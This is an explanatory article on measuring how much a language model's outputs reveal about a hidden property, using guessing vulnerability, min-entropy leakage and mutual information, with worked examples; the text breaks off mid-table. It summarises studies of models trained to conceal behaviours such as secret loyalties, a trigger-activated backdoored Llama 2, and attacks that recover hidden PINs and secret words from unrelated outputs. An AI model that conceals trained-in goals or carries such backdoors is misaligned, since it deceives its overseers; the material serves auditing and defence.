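# Measuring what a model's outputs reveal about a hidden property: guessing vulnerability, min-entropy leakage and mutual information

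## What does it mean for a model's outputs to reveal a hidden property?

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret from a system's visible behaviour. Almost every useful system leaks some information. For example, a login program that rejects a password reveals that the correct one is different, and the time a computer takes to encrypt a message can depend on the key (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, 2013). Since nobody can close every such leak, engineers need a way to tell which ones are small.

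With language models too, an observer sees what the model produces and tries to infer something hidden. An attacker may want a password in an assistant's instructions, and an auditor may want to know whether training has left a model with a goal that nobody intended. Guessing vulnerability and min-entropy leakage are based on the observer's chance of guessing the hidden property correctly in one try, while Shannon mutual information is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty, in bits. All three measures use a prior, a channel and a posterior.

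### What is hidden and what is seen

The hidden property, written X, is the fact about the model that the observer wants to know. It may be a secret in the context window, which is the text the model is given when it answers. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put random numbers of up to eight digits into the instructions of eight commercial models and told the models never to reveal them. All eight models refused every direct request. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of two-digit numbers, and trained a small separate model, a decoder, to guess the secret from the answers. With the most revealing prompts, the decoder correctly guessed every two-digit secret for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets for Opus. The researchers propose that a model told to protect 47 tends to leave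 47 out of its lists, and that a decoder can learn to infer the secret from the missing number.

Other hidden properties are in the model's weights. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 trained-in behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they had it. One model gives hints about a secret word that it never says, and another answers as if it knew the user's gender. X can also be a yes or no, such as whether a model has a planted behaviour at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of Llama 2 that behaves as an ordinary helpful assistant until a prompt begins with a certain trigger,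 and then keeps repeating a hateful sentence.

What the observer sees also varies. Any user of a chatbot sees sampled text. Some services also return token probabilities, which are the model's probabilities for each possible next word or piece of a word. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered hidden system messages from these probabilities and concluded that they expose considerably more than earlier work had suggested. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, also include the model's visible reasoning, and treat everything one query returns as a single variable. This is convenient because the same mathematics applies whether an observation is a word or a thousand numbers.

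An observer with the weights can also read the activations, the internal numbers a model computes to produce each token. In examples that Cywiński and colleagues picked for clarity, features linked to female gender were active inside the model while it generated text denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A model computes its token probabilities from its activations and draws its text from those probabilities, so each step towards the text can lose information about a secret in the prompt but cannot add any.

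### Prior, channel and posterior

The prior gives the probability of each value of X before the observer has seen anything. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible origins for it. A random procedure may have chosen the secret, as with the digits above, where every two-digit number had a prior of 1/100. The prior may also express only what the observer knows about the population the secret comes from. *AuditBench* has four models for each behaviour, so a model drawn from it at random has each behaviour with probability 1/14. An auditor of a newly trained commercial model has no such random draw to rely on, so the prior is a judgement that needs to be justified.

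The channel is a table with one row for each value of X. Each row gives the probability of every observation given that value, and sums to 1. When X is a secret in the context, the rows describe one model with different contexts. A trained-in property requires a different model for each value that training might have produced, which makes the table much harder to obtain.

A small example shows how the pieces fit. Take a model like the one that hints at a secret word, and suppose that the word is gold, moon or flag, each with probability 1/3. Asked for a hint, the model produces one of three: a hint about metal, about the sky or about cloth. Each word produces its own hint with probability 2/3 and each of the other two with probability 1/6. (The words are among those that Cywiński and colleagues used; the probabilities are invented.)

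| Secret word | Metal hint | Sky hint | Cloth hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| moon | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| flag | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Say the observer sees the metal hint. The first step is to multiply each entry in that column by the prior of its row. The results belong to the joint distribution, which gives the probability that a particular word and a particular hint occur together:

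- gold and metal: 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9
- moon and metal: 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18
- flag and metal: 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18

These add up to 1/3, the overall probability of a metal hint. Bayes' rule then divides each joint probability by that total:

P(x | y) = P(x) × P(y | x) / P(y)

This gives (2/9) / (1/3) = 2/3 for gold and (1/18) / (1/3) = 1/6 each for moon and flag. These three numbers are the posterior, the probabilities of the hidden values given the observation. The other two columns work the same way, so whichever hint appears, the observer's probabilities change from 1/3 for each word to 2/3 for one word and 1/6 for each of the others.

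The posterior here has the same numbers as a row of the channel only because the priors are equal and the table is symmetrical. If the prior is instead 8/10 for gold and 1/10 for each of the others, and the observer sees the sky hint, the joint probabilities are 8/60 for gold, 4/60 for moon and 1/60 for flag. The posterior is then 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The hint raises the probability of moon from 10% to about 31%, but gold, at about 62%, is still the best guess, even though the model gives the sky hint most often for moon.

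An output can reveal something about X exactly when at least two values of X with nonzero prior probability have different rows in the channel. If those rows are all the same, every posterior equals the prior and the observer learns nothing about X. This condition is the same whether or not the output text contains the secret or a denial that there is one.

Outputs of the same channel can also differ in how much they reveal. Alvim and colleagues work through a channel with three equally likely values and four outputs. One output appears half the time and rules out one value, leaving the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Another appears one time in twelve and identifies the value with certainty. A channel and a prior therefore produce a set of posteriors, each with its own probability, and anyone who wants a single number has to decide how to combine them.

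### The way of questioning belongs to the channel

How much a model leaks depends on the prompt as well as the model, so any result about leakage holds only for a stated way of questioning. With the planted behaviour in Llama 2, for example, the rows for "planted" and "clean" are nearly the same on an ordinary prompt, and the observer learns almost nothing from the answer. When the prompt begins with the trigger, one answer is nearly enough to tell whether the behaviour was planted.

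The differences are also large when the secret is in the context. Fairoze and colleagues found that requests for lists of numbers leaked most and that open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. The wording of the confidentiality instruction, which the observer may never see, also mattered. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5.4% of digits right under a terse one-line instruction and 64.3% under a long, emphatic one, where blind guessing would get 10%. Sampling settings also belong to the channel because they affect how much leaks. Kaneko and Baldwin report that lowering the temperature or nucleus threshold, which makes a model's choice of words less random, reduced the number of bits leaked per query.

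*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) gives the formal version. The output depends on the secret and on an input the observer chooses, so there is one table for each choice. Checking each choice separately is enough to find the largest possible leakage, because the observer gains nothing by choosing among them at random. A long conversation fits this scheme if a "choice" means a complete plan that fixes the next question after every possible answer.

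*Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) showed that the simple channel is no longer valid when secrets and observations alternate and influence each other. Such systems need a channel with memory and feedback. This might well apply to an assistant that keeps receiving new private documents while the observer talks to it, but it does not apply to a goal fixed in training before the conversation starts.

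### Ideal and real observers

The calculation with the three words relied on the assumption that the observer knew the table. This assumption is usual in the field, and Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024) also make it in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*. An ideal observer knows the prior and the channel and applies Bayes' rule without error. Nobody who sees the same output and has the same prior can guess better on average, so the ideal observer's success is an upper bound on everyone else's. A defender wants such a bound, but it is less reassuring to an auditor, because a high bound does not mean that the audit came close to it.

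The full table for a language model is too large to write out, since 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need 10^500 columns. But someone who has the weights and the exact prompt for each value of X can compute any single entry by multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive tokens. Amram (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, and so could compare an ideal observer with real ones.

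Amram told a model to love either owls or eagles and had it write sequences of numbers. Comparing how likely the same model found the sequences under each of the two real instructions identified the source perfectly from ten sequences. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two known sources does better than this comparison of likelihoods. The base model, an earlier version without the final stages of training, had only a short description of each possibility. With thirty sequences, it reached an AUC of 0.84. The AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair from the two sources correctly, so 0.5 is guesswork. When Amram asked the original model which instruction had produced the numbers, it reached 0.77.

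The gap was much wider for a more worrying secret. Amram gave the model a hidden desire to harm the user along with an order to act helpful and harmless, and filtered out any answer that looked suspicious. Given thirty answers, the base model scored 0.94 at distinguishing this model from one without the instruction. Working from the same text, the original model scored 0.36 when asked directly, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48. So a prompted classifier's failure to find a hidden property is weak evidence that none exists.

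The gap between an ideal observer and a real one can be even larger for activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. An ideal observer could therefore recover the whole prompt from those activations, including any secret it contains. The difficulty, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), is computing the answer efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm for an observer who has the activations at every position, but leave to future work the case where the observer has only those at the last position. Their theorem also covers only prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained-in goal shows up in the activations on a given question.

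Real observers have other limitations. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone point out that an attacker's prior beliefs may be inaccurate, misleading or out of date. An observer who doesn't know the channel also has to estimate it. Fairoze and colleagues did this by planting their own secrets in the context and recording how the answers changed, though their decoder still required knowing how many digits the secret had. Observers can also guess wrong despite having good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an AI agent acting as auditor sometimes failed to reach the right hypothesis from the evidence its tools had found.

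### Two claims about one model

Suppose that two ideal observers study the model with the secret word. One reports that the mutual information between the output and X is 0.33 bits. The other reports that seeing the output doubles the chance of guessing X correctly, from 1/3 to 2/3. Both are correct, although the leak sounds minor in the first report and serious in the second.

Someone who has only one of the two reports, and knows nothing else about the model, can't tell whether an attacker is likely to guess the property correctly. If the report is 0.3 bits, an attacker with a single guess may still be likely to succeed. If the report is that the chance of a correct guess doubled, it may only have risen from one in a million to two in a million.

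## What do guessing vulnerability and min-entropy leakage measure?

Guessing vulnerability is the probability that an ideal observer names the hidden property correctly in one try. Min-entropy leakage expresses, in bits, how much this probability changes once the observer sees the model's output. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi write in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) that min-entropy leakage became popular partly because it has a clear meaning for an attacker with a single guess.

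### The chance before and after an output

Before any output appears, the observer's best guess is the value with the largest prior probability. That probability is the prior vulnerability:

V(X) = the largest P(x)

In the secret-word example, all three words are equally likely, so V(X) = 1/3. For a random four-digit PIN, V(X) = 1/10,000. Vulnerability depends only on the largest probability, so if one value has probability 1/2, the vulnerability is 1/2, whether the remaining probability belongs to one other value or is spread over a million.

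After an output y, the best guess is the value with the largest posterior probability. Some outputs make guessing easier than others, so posterior vulnerability is an average in which each output counts as often as it occurs:

V(X | Y) = the sum over all y of P(y) × (the largest P(x | y))

There is a shortcut that avoids computing the posteriors. By Bayes' rule, P(y) × P(x | y) is the same number as the joint probability P(x) × P(y | x). The observer can therefore take the largest joint probability for each output and add these up:

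V(X | Y) = the sum over all y of (the largest P(x) × P(y | x))

In the example, the largest joint probability is 2/9 for each of the metal, sky and cloth hints. These sum to V(X | Y) = 2/3, twice the prior vulnerability. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi analyse a channel with the same entries in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (2009) and get the same ratio of 2.

### Why the most probable value is the best guess

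It may seem obvious that an observer should name the most probable value, but the proof is short and shows what the bound covers. A guessing strategy f names one value, f(y), for each output y. It succeeds when the output is y and the true value is f(y), so its overall chance of success is

the sum over all y of P(f(y)) × P(y | f(y))

Each term in this sum is one of the joint probabilities for that output, so it is no larger than the largest of them. The sum is therefore at most V(X | Y). Always guessing the value with the largest joint probability reaches this limit. Choosing at random among several values can't do better, because it gives a weighted average of their joint probabilities, which can't exceed the largest of them.

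Statisticians call this strategy the maximum a posteriori rule, and its error rate is the Bayes error or Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any observer can achieve. Since every guess is either right or wrong,

V(X | Y) = 1 − Bayes error

In the example, the Bayes error is 1/3. The equation also implies that if a classifier is trained to infer the hidden property from outputs, its true accuracy under the same prior and channel is a lower bound on posterior vulnerability.

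Posterior vulnerability is never below prior vulnerability, because the observer can ignore the output. The two are equal if the same guess is best for every output, as when gold has a prior probability of 8/10 and is still the most likely answer after every hint.

### From chances to bits

Min-entropy is the same information on a logarithmic scale:

H∞(X) = log₂ (1 / V(X))

With three equally likely words it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. For any number n of equally likely values it is log₂ n, which is also their Shannon entropy. When the values are not equally likely, min-entropy is lower than Shannon entropy, because it depends only on the easiest value to guess. The conditional form uses posterior vulnerability in place of prior vulnerability:

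H∞(X | Y) = log₂ (1 / V(X | Y))

After a hint, this is log₂ (3/2), or about 0.58 bits. Min-entropy leakage is the difference:

H∞(X) − H∞(X | Y) = log₂ (V(X | Y) / V(X))

The min-entropy leakage here is exactly 1 bit, and each bit corresponds to a doubling of the chance of a correct guess. The additive leakage, which is the difference V(X | Y) − V(X), is 1/3.

If an output can take at most 2^b values, seeing it reduces a secret's min-entropy by at most b bits, which follows from a result that *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) proves for cryptographic keys. A single yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double the chance of guessing the secret, whatever question the observer asks.

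The conditional form averages the chances of a correct guess and then takes the logarithm, whereas conditional Shannon entropy is an average of entropies. Dodis and colleagues explain the choice with an example. Suppose the output is a random string of 1,000 bits. If it begins with 0, the secret is identical to it, and if it begins with 1, the secret is a fresh random string. The secret then has a min-entropy of 0 after half of the outputs and 1,000 bits after the other half. The average of 500 bits would suggest that the secret is very hard to guess, but an observer who repeats the output as a guess is right slightly more than half the time. Averaging the chances first gives a conditional min-entropy of just under 1 bit, which matches the observer's chance of guessing correctly.

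A stricter definition ignores the average and considers only the most revealing output. *Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography* (Reyzin, 2011) presents both definitions. The stricter one gives a login program the same bad rating as a program that prints the password, because a random login attempt is occasionally correct and then leaves no uncertainty about the password. Geoffrey Smith raised this objection in 2009 to a similar worst-case measure. A low average also limits how often very revealing outputs can occur. If posterior vulnerability is 1/1,000, the observer's best guess can have more than a 1/10 chance of being correct at most 1% of the time.

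### Smith's case against the Shannon measures

Smith's paper, *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), turned vulnerability into a general measure of leakage. Aarhus University's lecture slides, *Quantitative security* (2025), reproduce its central pages. When Smith wrote, most researchers in the field used Shannon's quantities. They measured initial uncertainty by the secret's entropy, the leak by mutual information, and the remaining uncertainty by conditional entropy. They had applied these definitions to programs, side channels such as timing, and protocols for anonymous communication.

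For deterministic programs, mutual information is zero exactly when the output reveals nothing about the secret. Smith accepted this as a sanity check but pointed out that it doesn't make nonzero values meaningful. A defender told that 27 bits of uncertainty remain should be able to work out from that number how much danger the secret is in.

Smith then examined what the Shannon measures could guarantee. One known result converts conditional entropy into a lower bound on the average number of guesses an attacker needs. He found that this bound works quite well for a program that reveals the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number. But he objected that the average number of guesses can be huge even when the first guess has a good chance of success.

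Fano's inequality is closer to what a defender needs, since it gives a lower bound on the chance that a single guess fails. For the same program, that bound is 81%, which is correct but far too weak, because the guess actually fails in all but one of about 134 million cases. Smith also constructed two programs for which mutual information is higher for the one that is safer against a single guess, and used one of them to argue that the inequality can't be made much stronger in general.

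Smith solved this by starting with the guarantee and defining the measure from it. If the conditional min-entropy is h bits, one guess succeeds with probability 2^−h, so connecting the number to the threat requires no separate theorem. He noted that earlier work on anonymity protocols had already proposed the Bayes risk as a measure of protection.

Vulnerability is the chance of guessing the secret in one try, but real attackers often get more than one. Smith pointed out that m guesses succeed with a probability of at most m times the vulnerability, so if five guesses give an attacker a 50% chance, one guess must give at least 10%. This bound is useful for a login page that locks after five attempts, but much less useful against an attacker who can test millions of candidates offline. Smith also conceded that one number can't distinguish a system that occasionally reveals everything from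 one that always reveals most of the secret. Which is worse depends on whether the attacker has several guesses and whether a wrong guess raises an alarm.

Within two years, several researchers had developed the approach into a theory, which *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* (Smith, 2011) surveys. The slides from Aarhus University now present min-entropy as the consensus definition.

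### Ratio or difference

Min-entropy leakage depends only on the ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability. Braun and colleagues proposed a second measure, additive leakage, which is the difference between the two. They proved that under a single prior, both measures always rank two channels in the same order. The channels start from the same prior vulnerability, so the one with the higher posterior vulnerability has both the larger ratio and the larger difference. An engineer comparing two confidentiality instructions for the same random PIN can therefore use either measure.

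The rankings can differ when the priors differ, or when an analyst compares each channel's worst case over all priors. The table shows some changes in the chance of a correct guess.

| Chance before | Chance after | Ratio | Min-entropy leakage | Additive leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.0099 |
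| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.85 bits | 0.4 |
| 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 0.81 bits | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | about 30% | about 300,000 | 18.2 bits | 0.3 |

The first row describes a login program that accepts or rejects one attempt at a four-digit PIN. The program leaks 1 bit, as much as the hint about the secret word, although the attacker almost always fails. The rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is nearly eight times as large in bits as the rise from 50% to 90%, but about one-fortieth as large in percentage points.

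*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons to care about the difference between the chances of guessing a secret before and after seeing the output. First, a system that raises the chance from 2^−1000 to 2^−700 leaks 300 bits, but the secret is still safe in practice. Second, the difference helps an attacker decide whether an attack is worth its cost. If a secret is worth $10,000 and a wrong guess costs nothing, going from 50% to 90% is worth $4,000 on average, while going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is worth $99, so a $500 attack is worthwhile only in the first case.

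But the difference can mislead too. The last two rows of the table both have an additive leakage of 0.3, but Alvim and colleagues consider the rise from one in a million far more significant than the rise from 40%, because the first secret was practically safe before the leak and the second was already in serious danger. As a rough rule, they suggest calling a leak significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

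Neither number measures how easy the secret is to guess after the output is seen. In Smith's example of an election, each voter chooses between two candidates with equal probability, and the system publishes only each candidate's total. With one voter, the totals reveal the vote, so the chance of guessing it rises from 1/2 to 1 and the leakage is 1 bit. With six voters, the chance of guessing all six votes rises from 1/64 to 7/64, and the leakage is 2.8 bits. The leakage is larger with six voters, even though their votes are much harder to guess.

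The prior also limits both measures. If an auditor thinks a model is 50% likely to have a planted behaviour, even an output that reveals the answer with certainty leaks only 1 bit, because the chance of guessing correctly can only double, from 50% to 100%. So it is best to report the two vulnerabilities, since a reader can compute the ratio and the difference from them but can't recover them from the ratio or the difference alone.

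A recent attack on language models produced a large leak in both senses. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in a model's context and collected about 20 answers to unrelated requests, after strict filtering. They ranked all 10,000 possible PINs by how probable each would make those answers under the same model, which is the maximum a posteriori rule when every PIN is equally likely beforehand. The top candidate was correct for 24 of 50 PINs. The chance of a correct guess rose from 0.01% to about 48%, which is 12.2 bits of min-entropy leakage and an additive leakage of 0.48.

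### A measured case: the word behind the story

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, May 2026) tested whether models can keep a word out of their fiction. The researchers gave each model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one whose secret was a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first story would not raise the score.

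No story contained its secret word, but many revealed it. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The guesser chose correctly 79.3% of the time on Llama 4 Maverick's stories. Prior vulnerability is 1/2 by design, so min-entropy leakage is at least 0.67 bits out of a possible 1, and additive leakage is at least 0.29. These are lower bounds because the guesser is not an ideal observer. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 picked the right story 77.6% of the time when it read its own stories, while Opus scored 86.7% on the same ones.

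Larger models leaked more. In the Llama 3 family, the researchers detected no leakage at 3 or 8 billion parameters, but accuracy reached 84% at 70 billion. These three models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause. Gemma 3 is a cleaner comparison because all its sizes belong to one generation. Its accuracy was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83–84% at both 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend more to their instructions over a long text and write more varied stories, which leaves more choices for the secret to influence.

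The researchers also tried a stronger instruction, which told the model to avoid any theme or image that someone might associate with the word. For most models, the guesser's accuracy then fell well below 50%.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Same choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
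| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

An accuracy of 8.8% indicates a large leak. The optimality proof shows that an ideal observer never does worse than the prior, and an observer who knew about the instruction could choose the other story each time. GPT-5.4 wrote away from its secret so consistently that this rule would be right 91.2% of the time, which is a leakage of at least 0.87 bits. Under the milder instruction, reversing the choices for GPT-5.4 would be right only 58.1% of the time, so the stronger instruction made the leak worse on this test.

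The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because each model's 420 trials all come from the same 15 stories, paired in every possible way, so one unusually revealing story affects many trials. The researchers treated the trials as independent in their significance tests, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also used only single-word secrets, and the effect depended on the task. Short jokes leaked nothing, mostly because the models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was.

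Holtzman and West also had the guesser name the word outright, with up to 20 attempts, and it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials for Opus. By Smith's rule for several guesses, an ideal observer with one attempt would succeed at least about 2% of the time. Converting this to bits of leakage would require a prior, and it is not obvious which to use. An observer who knew the list of 15 words would start with a 1/15 chance of guessing correctly, while one who knew only that the secret was an English word would start with a far lower chance.

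On this harder task, the stronger instruction did protect the secret. Across all seven models, the number of words guessed fell from 45 in 210 trials to 2. A story that avoids everything to do with patience can help an observer choose between two candidate words, but it is little help in finding "patience" among all English words.

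## What does Shannon mutual information measure?

Shannon mutual information is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about the hidden property. It depends on the probabilities of all the property's values, not just the most probable one. A story that avoids everything related to its secret word can therefore have positive mutual information with that word, even if no reader could name the word.

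### Entropy before and after an output

If a value has probability P(x), learning that it is the true one brings log₂ (1 / P(x)) bits of surprise. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,000. Shannon entropy is the average surprise:

H(X) = the sum over all x of P(x) × log₂ (1 / P(x))

Shannon entropy is zero when one value is certain and highest when all the values are equally likely. For the three equally likely secret words, it is 1.585 bits, the same as their min-entropy.

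After an output y, the observer applies the same formula to the posterior. Conditional entropy is the average of the results, in which each output counts as often as it occurs, and mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

H(X | Y) = the sum over all y of P(y) × H(X | Y = y)

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

In the example, every hint leaves one word with probability 2/3 and the other two with 1/6 each. The likely word contributes 2/3 × log₂ (3/2) = 0.390 bits to the entropy, and each of the others contributes 1/6 × log₂ 6 = 0.431 bits. The total is 1.252 bits, so the mutual information is 1.585 − 1.252 = 0.33 bits (exactly one third).

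A single output can also increase uncertainty. Suppose again that gold has a prior probability of 8/10 and the other words 1/10 each, so the entropy is 0.922 bits. A metal hint lowers this to 0.382 bits, but a sky or cloth hint raises it to 1.239 bits because it makes gold less likely. Metal hints are common enough under this prior that the average entropy after a hint is 0.753 bits, so the mutual information is 0.922 − 0.753 = 0.169 bits.

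An equivalent formula uses the joint probabilities:

I(X; Y) = the sum over all x and y of P(x, y) × log₂ (P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)))

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, so the output is as informative about the secret as the secret is about the output. This symmetry is useful for deterministic programs, where the secret determines the output and the mutual information therefore equals the entropy of the output. In a 2011 talk, Smith gave the example of a program that leaks 9 bits by copying 9 bits of a random 64-bit number.

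### Messages and questions

Shannon explained what a figure such as a third of a bit means for communication. A sender uses a noisy channel many times and chooses the inputs so that a receiver can correct the errors. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any prior gives. Shannon's coding theorem states that the sender can transmit at any rate below the capacity with as small a chance of error as desired. Alvim notes that this may take many uses of the channel and a suitable code.

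The three-word channel has a capacity of 1/3 bit per hint. If a sender could choose a new secret word before every hint, a 1,000-bit message would need somewhat more than 3,000 hints. But an attacker looking for a password has no sender to help, because there is only one password and nobody chose it to be easy to recover from noisy hints. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) object to mutual information as a security measure partly because its practical meanings come from transmission and compression, which are different problems.

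This complaint predates computer security. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) noted that engineers had designed radar detectors to maximise the transmission rate, even though radar offers no opportunity for coding. He called this "unjustified" unless further analysis supported it.

Another interpretation of the measure, from Scholarpedia's article *Mutual information*, is the expected reduction in the number of yes-or-no questions needed to guess X. The questions may be about any set of values, such as "is the word gold or moon?" If four values have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, asking about them in order of decreasing probability takes 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy in bits.

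In general, though, entropy is only a lower bound on the average number of questions. With three equally likely words, the best strategy takes 1.667 questions on average, while the entropy is 1.585 bits. After a hint it takes 1.333, so the hint saves 1/3 of a question. This equals the mutual information, but only by coincidence. With three possible words, the observer needs a second question exactly when the first guess is wrong, so the saving is the additive leakage. When gold has a prior probability of 8/10, the average is 1.2 questions with or without a hint, even though the mutual information is 0.169 bits. The saving per secret approaches the mutual information only if the observer has many independent secrets to find and can ask questions about all of them together.

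*Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (2010) associates Shannon entropy with repeated questions about sets of values, and Bayes risk with a single question about one value. Attackers often can't ask about sets of values. For example, an attacker can use a login page to test whether the PIN is 4821, but not whether it is below 5,000.

### The score of a forecaster

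Mutual information has an exact meaning for a single output if the observer gives probabilities instead of a guess. Suppose the observer assigns a probability q(x) to each possible value x and receives a score of log₂ q(x) when the true value is x. The score is 0 if the observer gave the true value a probability of 1, and negative otherwise. It is minus infinity if the observer gave the true value a probability of 0, so overconfidence can lower the score without limit.

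Before any output, the forecaster's expected score is

the sum over all x of P(x) × log₂ q(x)

An honest forecaster sets q equal to the prior P, and the expected score is then −H(X). To see that no other forecast does better, subtract the honest score from the score for q. The difference is

the sum over all x of P(x) × log₂ (q(x) / P(x))

The natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1. Replacing each logarithm with this bound shows that the original sum is at most (the sum of q(x) − the sum of P(x)) / ln 2. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the original sum is at most zero, and it is zero only if q equals P. This is the Gibbs inequality.

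After an output y, the same argument applies to the posterior, so the best forecast is the posterior itself and its expected score is −H(X | Y = y). Averaged over outputs, that is −H(X | Y). The expected gain from seeing the output is therefore

−H(X | Y) − (−H(X)) = I(X; Y)

In the example, the forecaster starts by giving each word a probability of 1/3. After a hint, the forecaster gives 2/3 to the word it points to and 1/6 to each of the others. If the hint points to the right word, the probability on that word doubles and the score rises by 1 bit. If it points to a wrong word, the probability on the right word halves and the score falls by 1 bit. The hint is right two times in three, so the average gain is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a bit.

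This derivation requires a forecaster who knows the prior and the channel, and a reason to care about the logarithmic score, which is one of many ways to reward a forecast. It doesn't require a code, a series of secrets or anyone to answer questions. An auditor who has to state how likely it is that a model has a planted goal could reasonably accept this score, but a thief with one attempt at a PIN cares only whether the attempt succeeds.

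### Kelly's gambler

Kelly found a situation in which the logarithm arises without anyone choosing it as a score. He imagined a gambler who receives the results of chance events over a private wire, with some errors, while he can still bet at the original odds. The odds are fair, so a result with probability 1/3 pays three dollars for each dollar staked. The gambler divides all his money among the possible results, then bets everything he collects on the next event.

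Kelly measured success by the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money, in doublings per bet. He showed that the best fixed way to divide the money is in proportion to the posterior probabilities, which gives a growth rate of H(X) − H(X | Y). The proof uses the same maximisation as the forecaster's score, with shares of the money in place of the stated probabilities.

With the three words, the gambler puts 2/3 of his money on the word the hint points to and 1/6 on each of the others. When the hint is right, he gets back 3 × 2/3 = 2 times what he had. When it is wrong, he gets back 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 of what he had. Over 300 rounds, each with a new random word, he can expect about 200 doublings and 100 halvings. Each halving cancels a doubling, so his money will have doubled about 100 times overall, an average of 1/3 of a doubling per bet.

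A bolder gambler could bet everything on the most likely word each round. His average wealth would double each round instead of growing by a factor of 1.5, but that average comes from a small chance of winning a very large amount. He loses everything the first time a hint is wrong, so he has less than a 2% chance of having any money left after ten rounds.

The result depends on the gambler being able to reinvest his winnings. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. If all outcomes pay the same odds, that is the most probable one, so he makes the same choice as an observer with a single guess.

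The wire increases the best growth rate by the same amount even when the odds aren't fair, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. For investments more generally, mutual information is only an upper bound on the extra growth. Barron and Cover showed this, and *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) builds on their result.

Of the meanings above, only the forecaster's expected score holds exactly for one observation of one secret. Kelly's gambler bets on a series of independent secrets and reinvests the winnings, which someone who looks at one model once usually can't do. An auditing team that screens many separately trained models is closer to the gambler, but only if its gains and losses multiply from one model to the next.

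### The case for mutual information

Mutual information has the advantage of being zero only when the output and the hidden property are independent, which follows from the joint formula and the Gibbs inequality. Issa and colleagues treat this as a basic requirement for any leakage measure. Min-entropy leakage doesn't meet the requirement under a fixed prior, because it is also zero whenever the best guess is the same for every output.

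Smith illustrated this with a cancer test. The prior probability of cancer is 0.8%. The test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. A positive result raises the probability of cancer to 9.4%, nearly twelve times the prior, but "no cancer" is still the best guess. The table compares this test with the two versions of the secret-word example.

| Case | Entropy before | Average entropy after | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage |
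|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally likely words | 1.585 bits | 1.252 bits | 0.333 bits | 1 bit |
| Gold at 8/10 | 0.922 bits | 0.753 bits | 0.169 bits | 0 |
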